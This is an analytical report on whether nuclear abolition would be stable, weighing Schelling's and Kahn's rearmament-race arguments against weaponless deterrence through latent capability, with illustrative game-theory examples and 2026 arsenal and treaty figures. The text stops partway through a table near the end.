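# Would a world without nuclear weapons be stable? The rearmament argument and its parallel in debates on pausing AI

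## What would remain after the last nuclear weapon was dismantled

Nuclear disarmament is the reduction of nuclear arsenals. Its furthest goal is a world in which no state possesses an assembled nuclear weapon. Governments have endorsed that goal in one form or another since 1945. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, whose parties promise to negotiate towards that goal in good faith. Nine states hold nuclear weapons today.

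After the last nuclear weapon was dismantled, the engineers, plants, material and knowledge would remain, and a government that still had these could build again. Most writing on disarmament is about how to reach zero weapons, and a smaller literature is about whether zero would be stable. Some strategists conclude that any serious crisis at zero could start a race to rearm. Others think the ability to rebuild would discourage cheating, and a third group relies on inspection, enforcement and better political relations. A similar worry has since appeared in arguments about halting the development of the most capable AI systems. Critics fear that computing power and better methods would accumulate during the halt and come into use all at once when it ended.

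### Having a weapon and being able to make one

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the difference between having a bomb and being able to build one in a 1976 article, "Who Will Have the Bomb?" India had set off a nuclear explosion two years earlier and described it as peaceful, so it was unclear whether India "had" the bomb. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) recalled answering that India had the expertise, staff, laboratories and equipment to produce one if it decided to, and that this mattered more to people who asked than whether it had a finished device in storage. He compared India with Switzerland, whose army consists mostly of reservists with ordinary jobs. He said Switzerland did not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today.

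On this view, whether a state has the bomb is a matter of degree and of time. Schelling wrote in 2009 that the proper answer is "a schedule showing how many weapons (of what yield) a government could mobilize", and by when. One can write the schedule as a function N(t), the number of weapons a state could have ready t days after deciding to build them. For Russia today, N(0) is in the thousands. A world without nuclear weapons requires N(0) = 0 for every state but does not limit N(t) after that. Suppose that one disarmed state could have ten weapons in a month and another would need three years for its first. Both comply with the treaty, but only the first could arm itself during a six-week crisis.

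Schelling noted that the United States took about five years to build its first two weapons from nothing. He estimated that India, having already produced weapons, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. He did not explain how he reached the estimate for India, and how quickly real states could rebuild is a separate empirical question. He concluded that there can be no world without nuclear weapons if that means a world without the means to mobilise them, and this conclusion does not depend on the exact number.

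The same holds for ordinary arms. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), Schelling pointed out that the United States was close to total disarmament in September 1939 by the standards of 1944. Almost none of the munitions its forces would later use existed yet. That slowed American participation in the war but did not prevent it.

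Latent capability is the usual name for the people, plants, material and knowledge that would let a state without nuclear weapons build them. Many countries with a civil nuclear industry have some of it as a by-product. A state might also maintain it on purpose, so that the prospect of rebuilding deters others, and it then has a virtual arsenal. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010), a study by a former American non-proliferation official, distinguishes the accidental option from the deliberate policy and prefers the term "countervailing reconstitution" for the policy. Reconstitution by itself means rebuilding nuclear weapons after giving them up. A breakout is a state's move, open or secret, to break the agreed limit and gain the forbidden capability. The state might restart production or bring out warheads it had hidden. One state's reconstitution may be a response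 to another's breakout, and an observer who sees only the responding state's factory start up may find it hard to tell whether it is a response or a breakout.

It is also not obvious what counts as zero. Ford describes a 1997 proposal by Michael Mazarr, an American defence analyst, under which states would take warheads off their missiles and partly dismantle their forces, while remaining able to reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. China is already thought to store the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, yet it still counts as a nuclear-armed state. Zero, as used here, requires dismantling the weapons themselves. A treaty's drafters would have to decide how far the dismantling must go and who would keep the parts, and their decisions would change the early part of every state's rearmament schedule.

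### The material

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and raising that share takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a separate plant has to extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. Both routes need large, costly installations that take years to build and that outsiders have a fair chance of noticing. The other requirements are mostly knowledge and industrial skill, which are more widespread. Producing the material is therefore usually the slowest step for a state starting from nothing, and a state that already has the material can skip it.

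Dismantling a warhead does not destroy its uranium or plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so governments cannot wait for it to decay. They can blend weapons uranium down into reactor fuel, but plutonium is harder to dispose of. Until they dispose of both, each dismantled weapon adds to a stock of material that could be used to build new ones.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use, measures such stocks in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of one explosive device. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope). These figures are accounting thresholds that allow for losses in processing.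 A tonne of plutonium is 125 significant quantities.

The plants that make fissile material are large, but a bomb needs only a small amount of it. Schelling remarked that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and he thought that a government hiding some would have only a whistle-blower to fear. He may have been too pessimistic about inspectors, but a state that had kept some material could still rearm much sooner, and much less visibly, than one that had to produce more. Fissile material production also limits the size of arsenals, so outside analysts use it to estimate those that governments keep secret. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) work partly from the amount of fissile material that each state has probably produced.

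### Crisis stability and the summer of 1914

Whether the shape of these schedules is dangerous depends on what they would lead governments to do in a crisis. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side gains by arming or striking first. *Arms and Influence*, by Thomas Schelling, describes the classic example of instability, the outbreak of the First World War. The continental powers had built their war plans on railways and reservists. They could bring an army to the border in a few days, and whichever army got there first could exploit the other's unreadiness. Stopping the trains once they were running would throw the whole operation into confusion. Worst of all, a country took the same steps to get ready for war as to start one, so its neighbours could not tell which it was doing.

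Russia's choices show how this could leave a government without a safe option. Full mobilisation might have been a prudent precaution against a German attack, but it would have threatened Germany and might have led Germany to mobilise too. Mobilising against Austria alone would not have threatened Germany, but it would have left Russia open to a German attack because the Russian army could not convert a partial mobilisation into a full one.

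Suppose a government values continued peace at W, moving first at F, and being the victim of the other side's first move at S, with W greater than F and F greater than S. If it thinks the other side will move with probability p, then waiting is worth (1 − p)W + pS. Moving first becomes the better choice once p rises above (W − F)/(W − S). With invented values of 0 for peace, −20 for a war the government starts, and −100 for a war the enemy starts, the government will wait only while it puts the chance of an enemy move below one in five. If a war it starts is instead valued at −90, it will wait until that chance reaches nine in ten. Each government knows that its rival faces a similar choice, so any sign of alarm on one side raises p for the other. Attacking first because the other side seems about to attack or to arm is called preemption.

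Mobilisation need not lead to war as it did in 1914. Schelling noted that if all the major powers had been islands, as Britain was, the technology of the time would have favoured the country under invasion, and waiting would have been safe. The danger came from a combination of speed, geography and vulnerability. Anyone who applies the example to nuclear rearmament has to show that the first state to finish a few weapons would gain an advantage like that of the first army to reach the frontier, and that its rival could not safely wait.

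What each side can see also matters. According to Schelling, Cold War planners held two conflicting ideas about preparations in a crisis: they should be unnoticeable, so as not to alarm the enemy, or so visible that an enemy who saw none could be sure none were under way. He thought that, on balance, the planners agreed to keep mobilisation in a crisis to a minimum. In a world without nuclear weapons, however, mobilisation would be the only way to get one.

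### When people have argued about it

The question has come up whenever abolition looked like a serious proposal. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations effort to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses and eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments, as *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025) recounts. In March 1946 the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed international ownership of nuclear plants, and Ford finds in it the first appeal to the ability to rebuild as a deterrent. Around 1960, during talks on "general and complete disarmament", the strategist Herman Kahn wrote on the value of a mobilisation base under arms control, and Schelling published "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" in 1962. Jonathan Schell, a writer and disarmament activist, turned the idea into a case for abolition in *The Abolition* (1984). In the 1990s a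 RAND study for the US Air Force and a book of essays edited by Mazarr developed the idea of virtual arsenals. In January 2007 Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn, four veterans of American security policy, endorsed a world without nuclear weapons in *The Wall Street Journal*. George Perkovich and James Acton published *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* in 2008, President Obama adopted the goal in Prague in April 2009, and the papers by Schelling and Ford belong to the debate that followed. Schelling complained that hardly anyone in this revival had asked why the disarmed world should be safer.

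### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The world is still far from having no nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert. The other 2,442 were retired and awaiting dismantlement. According to SIPRI (2026), Russia had 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The estimate for military stockpiles rose by about 130 in a year, partly because SIPRI revised its assessment of Russian forces.

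New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) quotes the president of the UN General Assembly as saying that this left those forces without binding limits for the first time since 1972. Outside analysts also no longer have the official data that the two governments declared under the treaty. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators at the NPT review conference that spring removed from the draft a direct call for both countries to begin talks on a replacement.

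The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The main obstacle, though not the only one by its president's account, was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. Iran attended as a state without nuclear weapons, so the dispute was over what it might build and how soon.

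States that want a faster route to disarmament have the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021 and has 75 parties and 26 further signatories. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 and was due to run until 4 December, with delegates working on a plan for the next five years. South Africa held the presidency, and Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) quotes South Africa's foreign minister calling it the only country to have developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them. The treaty bans its parties from developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, but they can still have reactors, enrichment plants and people who know how to run them.

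## The case that zero would be unstable

Thomas Schelling spent almost fifty years asking what would keep a disarmed world at peace. He discussed the question in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1962) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Ford reads the conclusion of his 2009 essay as a summary of the 1962 article. Schelling thought drastic cuts to the Russian and American arsenals made sense, but he had doubts about the last step, from some weapons to none. In 2009 he cited only two recent works as exceptions to the general silence about that step. One was "The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy" (2007), a newspaper article by Harold Brown, a former American defence secretary, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA. The other was "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited" (2008), by the political scientist Charles Glaser.

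Whether zero would be "unstable" depends partly on the definition. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, quote a narrow one from James Acton, under which a situation is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to. A disarmed world easily passes that test because nobody has a weapon to use, but the critics worry about the weeks after somebody starts to build one. Reppy and Kelleher prefer a wider test, in which states have no compelling reason to preempt and no reason to acquire more weapons, and a disturbance sets off reactions that restore the balance. They contrast this with an early model of economic growth in which any departure from the right path grew worse by itself. By this wider test, zero would be unstable if one government's precautions gave its rivals grounds for stronger ones.

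### The argument in five steps

Put as a list of premises, the argument is short:

1. Abolition would leave the knowledge, much of the industry and probably some of the material in place, so several governments could build nuclear weapons again.
2. A major war would still be possible.
3. In a major war, or when one seemed near, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were going to rearm.
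4. The first government to finish a few weapons could use them, or threaten to use them, to stop its enemy from finishing.
5. Each government would therefore hurry to finish first, and would spend the years of peace preparing to hurry.

Hardly anyone disputes that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would remain, so the disagreement starts with whether a major war could happen. Schelling remarked that one might hope for an end to major wars in a world without nuclear weapons, but that such a world had always had major wars. The world of 1939 had no nuclear weapons, yet within six years the United States had invented them, built them and dropped two on Japan, and a country rearming in a future war would not have to invent them first. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, adds in a paper on abolition that the era before the atomic bomb was far deadlier, so reaching zero would not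 guarantee greater stability. Much besides the bomb changed after 1945, so this comparison is weak evidence that nuclear weapons keep the peace, but it is enough to support the more modest premise that a major war could happen.

A government could conclude that its rivals might rearm just by asking what it would do in their place, even if it had no intelligence about them. Schelling believed that a "responsible" government would make sure it had fissile material available in a crisis, perhaps at the bottom of a well, where the water would shield it from radiation detectors. Such a government must at least assume that other responsible governments will do the same. A good record of compliance would do little to remove the suspicion, because a careful cheat would have the same record as an honest state.

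The pressure to rearm would be greatest on whichever side was losing a war. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), countries would somehow have to convince one another that they were ready to fight and lose a major war without going back to nuclear weapons. The incentives to rearm first, and then to use the weapon to stop the other side from rearming, would be much greater than in the Second World War, when few people understood what such weapons could do or how to make them. Reppy and Kelleher expect that as arsenals shrink, some nuclear states will see their weapons as a counterweight to an enemy with overwhelming conventional forces. At zero, such a state would face that enemy without nuclear weapons.

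A government might wait if it trusted somebody else to stop its rival. Plans for total disarmament generally include an international authority with its own force. In passages from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling said the hardest strategic problem for such a force would be stopping a major country from rearming. Containing the country within its borders would not stop it from rearming unless it was vulnerable to a blockade. He also doubted that anyone would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons against a country for starting to rearm.

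Schelling concluded that in a world without nuclear weapons, the United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps half a dozen or a dozen other countries would have plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice and to mobilise or commandeer missiles and aircraft to carry them. They would also have lists of each other's nuclear facilities to attack, and they would hold drills. He called this "a nervous world". It would also be expensive. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) had already complained that officials still talked as though disarmament could only save money.

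Schelling was less certain in his 2009 essay than this account suggests. He asked several questions about war in a disarmed world, such as whether a government would lose a war without resorting to nuclear weapons, and said he hoped for favourable answers. He also said that he had not seen anyone work through the scenarios that would settle the matter. Yet in his conclusion he stated flatly what would happen. The five steps are plausible, but they concern a situation no government has ever faced, and several depend on facts that he did not examine.

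### What the winner of a race could do

The chain depends heavily on what a government would gain by finishing first. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that a difference in lead times could be decisive, whether rearmament took days or months. The side that believed it could be first to a few dozen megatons would expect to dominate its opponent. If one state needs 60 days to build its first weapons and its rival needs 90, the faster state has the only nuclear weapons in the world for 30 days.

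Schelling described three things it might do with that month. It might fire its first weapons at the places where the enemy was rearming, keep building more, and demand surrender. It might only threaten to fire, and insist that the enemy stop rearming and let in "inspectors" or "saboteurs" to search for people, laboratories and hidden material. Or it might attack the enemy's leadership while demanding surrender. He added that he could think of worse, and that governments would do all of it in self-defence. He recalled that people still speculated that, if Germany had not already surrendered in 1945, the United States might have dropped one of its first bombs on Berlin and demanded entry for teams to find and destroy the German nuclear establishment.

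Herman Kahn had described much the same temptation in 1960, in *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a disarmament agreement breaking down and one side getting well ahead, either because it had cheated earlier or because it was better at rearming. In a passage that Ford quotes, he suggested that this side might feel it had to "perform a great public service by arranging a stop to the arms race", which it could do most reliably by stopping its opponent. Kahn was being sardonic, but the motive he had in mind was respectable. The leading state would be trying to prevent a return to the balance of terror, and it would have only a short time to do so.

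The attack could come before anyone had rebuilt a weapon. Schelling wrote in 1966 that high explosives, commandos or saboteurs might be enough to destroy nuclear facilities. He compared those facilities to the king in chess. Each side would protect them above everything else, and winning the rearmament race would be enough to win the war. A state that bombed a nuclear power's weapons plants today would risk nuclear retaliation within hours, whereas at zero it would risk a conventional war, which it might already be fighting. With the missiles and warheads gone, an attacker would also have fewer targets and could concentrate on the plants, the laboratories and the people who worked there.

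Inspection would make this problem worse in one respect. In 2009 Schelling noted that an owner who lets inspectors into a warhead store can no longer keep its location secret from an enemy who plans to attack it. Regular inspections of a disarmed state's nuclear plants would likewise reveal their locations to its rivals, even as they reassured those rivals that the plants were making nothing forbidden. Schelling expected intelligence services in a disarmed world to give nothing higher priority than the exact location and readiness of these sites.

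Schelling did suggest one way out, a crash "rearmament agreement". Instead of racing, all sides would build small arsenals, just large enough to deter, and would check each other's progress through the inspection system already used for disarmament. He was not confident about it. The rivals would have to agree on numbers and a timetable in the middle of a crisis, and then keep their arsenals equal as they built them. But inspectors would already be in place, which negotiators of earlier arms treaties could not count on. The suggestion also shows that he thought the safe, stable outcome was a world in which each side had a few weapons and could see that the other had no more.

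Some of Schelling's evidence counts against the bleakest of these scenarios. His essay lists wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons, including the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Both powers failed in those wars, but neither used nuclear weapons to avoid failure. Schelling attributed much of this restraint to a taboo on nuclear use. It may not carry over to a rearmament crisis, since neither war threatened the nuclear power's survival and neither enemy was about to acquire a bomb. Still, a government that had just finished its first weapon would have strong reasons to hesitate before using it. Alex Bollfrass, replying to Schelling for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote that it was far from self-evident that the urge to preempt would be irresistible.

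### Why a small cache would matter so much

Kahn thought the trouble would begin before any race to rearm. If every government agreed to disarm completely, each would have to presume that some others were hiding a few weapons or components, and would be tempted to hide some of its own as a hedge. He called such a world "hopelessly unstable" unless someone found a reliable way to deal with hidden caches.

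Kahn reasoned that a violation of an arms agreement is tolerable if its military effect is small in proportion to the existing balance, because the other side then has time to correct it. A state that hides ten warheads has 1,010 against its rival's 1,000 if each declares 1,000, 60 against 50 if each declares 50, and ten against none if each declares none.

The effect on the victim changes even more than the ratio does. The United States spread out its Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one of them. Ten extra warheads fired at 1,000 such missiles would leave about 990 to fire back, so the cheat would have gained almost nothing. At zero, the same ten warheads could destroy ten plants and laboratories, which might be most of what the victim needed to rearm, and the victim would have nothing to fire back. Inspectors could therefore miss ten weapons and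 still do their job under a treaty that allowed 1,000, but under a treaty that allowed none they would have to find every weapon. Kahn concluded that complete disarmament depended almost wholly on there being no violations at all, which he did not expect anybody to achieve.

In *twelve nonissues and twelve almost nonissues*, a Hudson Institute essay written when the world had almost 50,000 nuclear weapons, Kahn argued that governments would not destroy all of them even under a ban. He found it unacceptable that those with hidden weapons or material would gain an extraordinary advantage over everyone else. Hidden material is the lesser danger, because a state with enough plutonium for ten warheads still has to build them, while a state with ten hidden warheads has a monopoly from the first day. How much of a head start the material gives depends on how long rivals need to make their own weapons.

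The same arithmetic makes very small arsenals risky too. Reppy and Kelleher report an argument by George Lewis, an expert on missile defence, that if the largest powers each had fewer than about 500 weapons, improving defences could make a state less sure that it could retaliate. It would then want more warheads. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a mathematical study, argues more generally that if a state's security consists in being able to inflict painful punishment on an attacker, near-complete disarmament is necessarily hazardous. But on most of the study's assumptions, mutual cuts to moderate levels do not raise the chance of war and may lower it. This agrees with Schelling's position in 2009, and it means that the argument against zero does not support keeping arsenals near their present size.

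### Why fear would be enough

The argument also works without the cheats and opportunists in the earlier examples. In the following example, which uses numbers invented for this report, two disarmed governments are in a crisis. Each must decide whether to stay disarmed ("hold") or rearm, and neither can see what the other is doing until it is too late to respond. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government whose choice is in the left-hand column.

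| | The other holds | The other rearms |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 0 | −20 |
| **Rearm** | −1 | −4 |

If neither government rearms, the crisis passes and neither loses anything. If both rearm, each pays for a new arms race and lives with its dangers. A government that rearms alone loses a little money and reputation and gains nothing from its advantage, so it would rather have held off. The worst outcome for a government is to hold off while the other rearms. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which both governments do best when neither rearms, and each is willing to hold off if it is sure enough that the other will too.

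How sure it has to be follows from the numbers. Let p be the chance that the other government rearms. Then:

- Holding is worth (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−20) = −20p.
- Rearming is worth (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−4) = −1 − 3p.

Rearming is better when −1 − 3p is greater than −20p, which is true when p is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. A government that was 90 per cent sure of its rival's restraint would therefore still rearm, even though it wanted only to be left alone. The threshold was higher in the earlier example of waiting or attacking, at least one in five, because attacking is a much bigger step than rearming.

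Several small risks can add up to fear of this size. Suppose each government thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that its rival is determined to rearm whatever happens, and a 4 per cent chance that a peaceful rival would rearm because of a false alarm. The total chance that the rival rearms is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.04, or just under 7 per cent, which is over the threshold. Each government can also work out that its rival is making the same calculation. Once it expects the rival to reach the same answer and rearm, p rises from 7 per cent to nearly 100.

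Zero would be even harder to sustain with more rivals. Each of nine former nuclear powers would have eight others to think about. If each of the eight had a 1 per cent chance of rearming, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁸, or nearly 8 per cent. Not all of these countries are enemies of one another, and alliances would help. But a country could also cause alarm openly. Schelling wondered whether a political party could campaign to leave the zero treaty, and how other countries would respond.

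Schelling had analysed this kind of spiral in a 1958 essay, "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack". In its opening example, a householder with a gun meets a burglar with a gun, and both would be happy for the burglar to leave. As Prospect's *The last nuclear weapons treaty between the US and Russia* recounts, the householder cannot be sure that the burglar knows this. The burglar may also think that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. Either might fire only to avoid being shot by someone who was also acting in self-defence. The American bomb project was somewhat similar. The fear that Germany might build a bomb first drove much of the early work, but the German project turned out never to have come close to a weapon.

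In the example, zero can last or collapse, because each government does what it expects the other to do, which makes both restraint and rearmament self-sustaining. Alarms that leave p below 6 per cent die away, but larger ones grow until both governments rearm. So a disarmed world could look stable for decades, and nobody would know how large an alarm it could withstand until one set off rearmament.

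### What the critics have to assume

The 6 per cent depends on the numbers in the table, and changing them shows which facts the critics' case depends on. Let c be a government's loss from rearming alone, d its loss if both rearm, and v its loss from holding while the other rearms. A government does better to rearm once the chance that the other will rearm exceeds c/(c + v − d). With c = 1, d = 4 and v = 20, this threshold is 1/17. If v is only 5, it rises to one half. If being left behind is no worse than mutual rearmament, a government has no reason to rearm out of fear. With v back at 20, if sanctions or the risk of attack raise the loss from rearming alone from 1 to 4, a government will hold until the chance that the other rearms reaches one in five.

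To keep the threshold low, then, the critics must first assume that states could rebuild quickly. Schelling's remark that days or months would make no difference is only partly right. It holds for the length of the leader's monopoly, which depends on the gap between the two sides, and that gap could be a month whether rebuilding takes two months or three years. But if rebuilding takes three years, a war may end first, and other governments would have much more time than in two months to learn of the work, negotiate, impose sanctions or bomb the plants.

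The argument depends just as much on the first lead being decisive. If the first few weapons enable their owner to disarm or coerce its rival, being left behind is a catastrophe, and v is large. If the rival can disperse its people and material, survive a handful of explosions and finish its own weapons anyway, v falls towards d, and there is less reason to hurry. Waltz also doubted that factories could deter as weapons do, and thought that disarmament would bring back a temptation to move first that secure arsenals had removed. Neither he nor Schelling showed how many weapons a government would need before it dared to act on that temptation. The first few would be untested in their new form, and their owner could not be certain that it had found all of the enemy's sites.

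The table's −20 and Kahn's hidden cache both depend on poor detection. A government that discovers its rival's work in good time can follow, if it can still catch up, and would end up with −4 instead. But better detection would not remove every danger. A wartime race might be quite open, and Schelling wrote that governments might make their efforts "purposely conspicuous". Even good inspectors would only confirm to a government that cannot catch up that it is behind, and it may decide to attack while it still can.

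Finally, the critics' argument works only if the armed world is calmer than the disarmed one. Schelling thought it was. The great powers had spent a couple of decades learning to protect their forces, by spreading missiles out and putting some in submarines, so that each side could still retaliate after an attack and could therefore wait when in doubt. He wrote in 2009 that no nuclear arms race among the existing powers was in sight, and that the world should not trade this "nuclear quiet" for one in which a brief race to rearm could become every former nuclear state's overriding concern. That description no longer fits well in 2026, when Russia and the United States have no treaty limits on their strategic forces and several of the smaller arsenals are growing.

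Historians have also questioned how calm the earlier decades were. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that Schelling was advising on nuclear coercion while he was writing about stability. In a memo that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of July 1961, Schelling proposed that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use a few of them to frighten and bargain rather than to destroy military targets. Gavin observes that Soviet leaders could have mistaken such a signal for the start of a general war and responded with their full arsenal. An American president who foresaw this would have had reason to strike massively first. Schelling attributed the same urge to preempt to a disarmed world, but here it arose between two states with large arsenals. Reppy and Kelleher note that nobody can prove that deterrence, rather than luck, explains why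 no one has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

Schelling also supplied an argument for the other side. In *Arms and Influence* he allowed that some instability can make governments more careful, just as a canoe may be safer than a rowboat if the passengers know how easily it tips. Leaders who believed that any crisis at zero could become a nuclear crisis might try harder to avoid crises. The argument is hard to rely on, since he also observed that leaders on the brink of war are always inexperienced, and those of 1914 did not understand the mobilisation plans they set in motion. But it applies to a disarmed world at least as well as to an armed one.

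The danger of a world without nuclear weapons depends on how large a nuclear war would be as well as how likely. Russia and the United States each have thousands of nuclear weapons in military stockpiles today. A race from zero would begin with a few weapons on one side, although it would produce large arsenals again if it went on long enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a nuclear war were five times as likely at zero but killed a tenth as many people. The expected number of deaths would then be half as large. Schelling could therefore be right that every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, even if zero were no more dangerous than keeping the weapons.

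## The case that the ability to rebuild would deter cheating

Schelling and Kahn worried that several governments could rebuild their weapons after abolition. Other writers have seen this ability to rebuild as a reason for confidence. If a government's rivals can all rebuild, breaking the agreement will start a new arms race instead of giving it a monopoly, and it may decide that cheating is not worth it.

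### How the idea developed

The American Acheson-Lilienthal Report arrived at the idea because of a practical problem with international ownership. Every plant has to be in some country, and the report did not expect guards from its proposed Atomic Development Authority to be able to hold one against the host country's army. The existing plants were in the United States, so other countries would have had to trust American intentions or start secret projects of their own.

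The drafters therefore proposed spreading the plants among the major powers. Ford explains that a government could still seize the plant on its territory, but its rivals would then seize theirs, leaving it in a race with little hope of a monopoly. Seizure would also be hard to hide, because the plant's staff would work for the Authority. The scheme went into the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations without success.

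Jonathan Schell wanted to do without the international authority, because he thought earlier plans had failed by requiring something like a world government, which hardly any state wanted. In *The Abolition* he proposed an agreement that would let states keep their own means of making nuclear weapons, up to a defined level of readiness. If a state broke the agreement and built weapons, the states it threatened would build up to match it, and the world would return to something like the Cold War balance. In this system of "weaponless deterrence", he wrote, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". He also wanted large, openly tested defences against whatever small, untested force a cheat had built in secret.

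In the 1990s American analysts thought more about how long rebuilding would take. Two of the analysts who wrote the RAND study imagined the major powers keeping a few weapons intact and planning to rebuild many hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months. Michael Mazarr's scheme was smaller and much faster, with a few dozen weapons to be reassembled from stored parts in days or weeks. Stored parts would let other states respond to a breakout sooner, but they would also speed up the breakout itself by just as much.

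An enemy might bomb the factories before a country could rebuild its weapons. To address this problem, Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, two scientists who had long advised the American government, proposed hardening the means of rebuilding, burying them deep underground and distributing them over many places. In the same paper, written for a Hoover Institution conference in 2010, they said it was not yet clear whether a world without nuclear weapons was consistent with strategic stability.

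Ford calls a deliberate policy of readiness to rebuild "Tier One" reconstitution. "Tier Two" is the capacity that civil industry creates as a by-product, which exists without anyone having to agree to it. In 1997 analysts thought that as many as 40 countries were technically able to build nuclear weapons, and that 22 possessed or controlled separated plutonium. Many states could therefore eventually respond to a breakout under any abolition treaty, and a Tier One policy would make their response faster and better protected.

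Governments have tried to benefit from nuclear weapons they had not built. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a study of such threats, distinguishes three ways they might work: a state can threaten to acquire the bomb, threaten to build one and use it later, or leave its enemy in doubt about what it already has. It is hard to tell whether Kukoč's warning had any effect, since there may have been no plan to attack Yugoslavia. Japan got a clearer benefit, although from an ally. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to repeat her country's security guarantees, and Japan's foreign minister said that these made a Japanese bomb unnecessary.

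The political scientist Fuhrmann (2026) argues in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that the ability to build nuclear weapons is most likely to deter rivals when a state can make fissile material, can reassure others that it is not bent on arming, and has a great deal at stake. He thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed, partly because few observers believe they have bomb programmes. A former nuclear power that stored weapon parts in bunkers and regularly practised assembling them could build a bomb much faster than any of these states, but would struggle to reassure anybody. Deterrence depends on that reassurance, because a rival has little reason to keep the agreement if it expects the other side to rearm anyway.

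### A higher tipping point

In the earlier game between two disarmed governments, the one that held off while its rival rearmed lost 20, because it had no answer. Suppose now that it can follow its rival within weeks. It ends up in the same armed stand-off as if both had rearmed together, which costs it 4, and its late start costs it perhaps 2 more. With p again the chance that the other government rearms, and a loss of 6 in place of 20:

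- Holding is worth −6p.
- Rearming is worth −1 − 3p, as before.

Rearming is now better only when p is above one third, up from a threshold of about 6 per cent. A 7 per cent alarm, which was enough to start a race under the old numbers, now fades without starting one.

This would calm frightened governments, but some might also break out for gain. Suppose a government gets 0 by keeping the agreement, gains 10 if it has the only nuclear weapons for long enough to exploit them, and loses 4 if its rivals match it in time. If the chance that they match it is q, breakout has an expected value of 10(1 − q) − 4q, or 10 − 14q, so the government will keep the agreement only if q is above 10/14, or about 71 per cent. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, but a larger gain from breakout would require a higher q to deter it.

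Rebuilding in response to cheating takes political will as well as factories. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND authors, wondered what president would restart American production over anything less than an extraordinary threat if doing so would set off nuclear programmes around the globe. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, pointed out that governments tend to overlook violations when admitting them would have unpleasant consequences. His example was the Allied inspectors who ignored evidence that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles. Such hesitation uses up part of the response window, the time between the discovery of a breakout and the point after which nobody can counter it.

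### Whether the means to rebuild would survive

The loss of 6 depends on the slower government still having its factories when it needs them. Schell accepted that weaponless deterrence requires this, and nearly all later writers on the subject have agreed.

In an illustrative case, two states need the same amount of time to build a first weapon, and each then finishes one a week. One state starts three weeks before the other, so it has three weapons before its rival has any. The rival has spread its work over ten sites, each of which can produce weapons by itself, and one weapon destroys one site. If the leader attacks with all three weapons, it uses up its arsenal, but seven sites remain and the rival still finishes its first weapon on time.

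The table shows how easily the result reverses when one assumption changes and the rest stay as they were.

| Change | Leader's weapons before the rival's first | Rival's sites | Sites left after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
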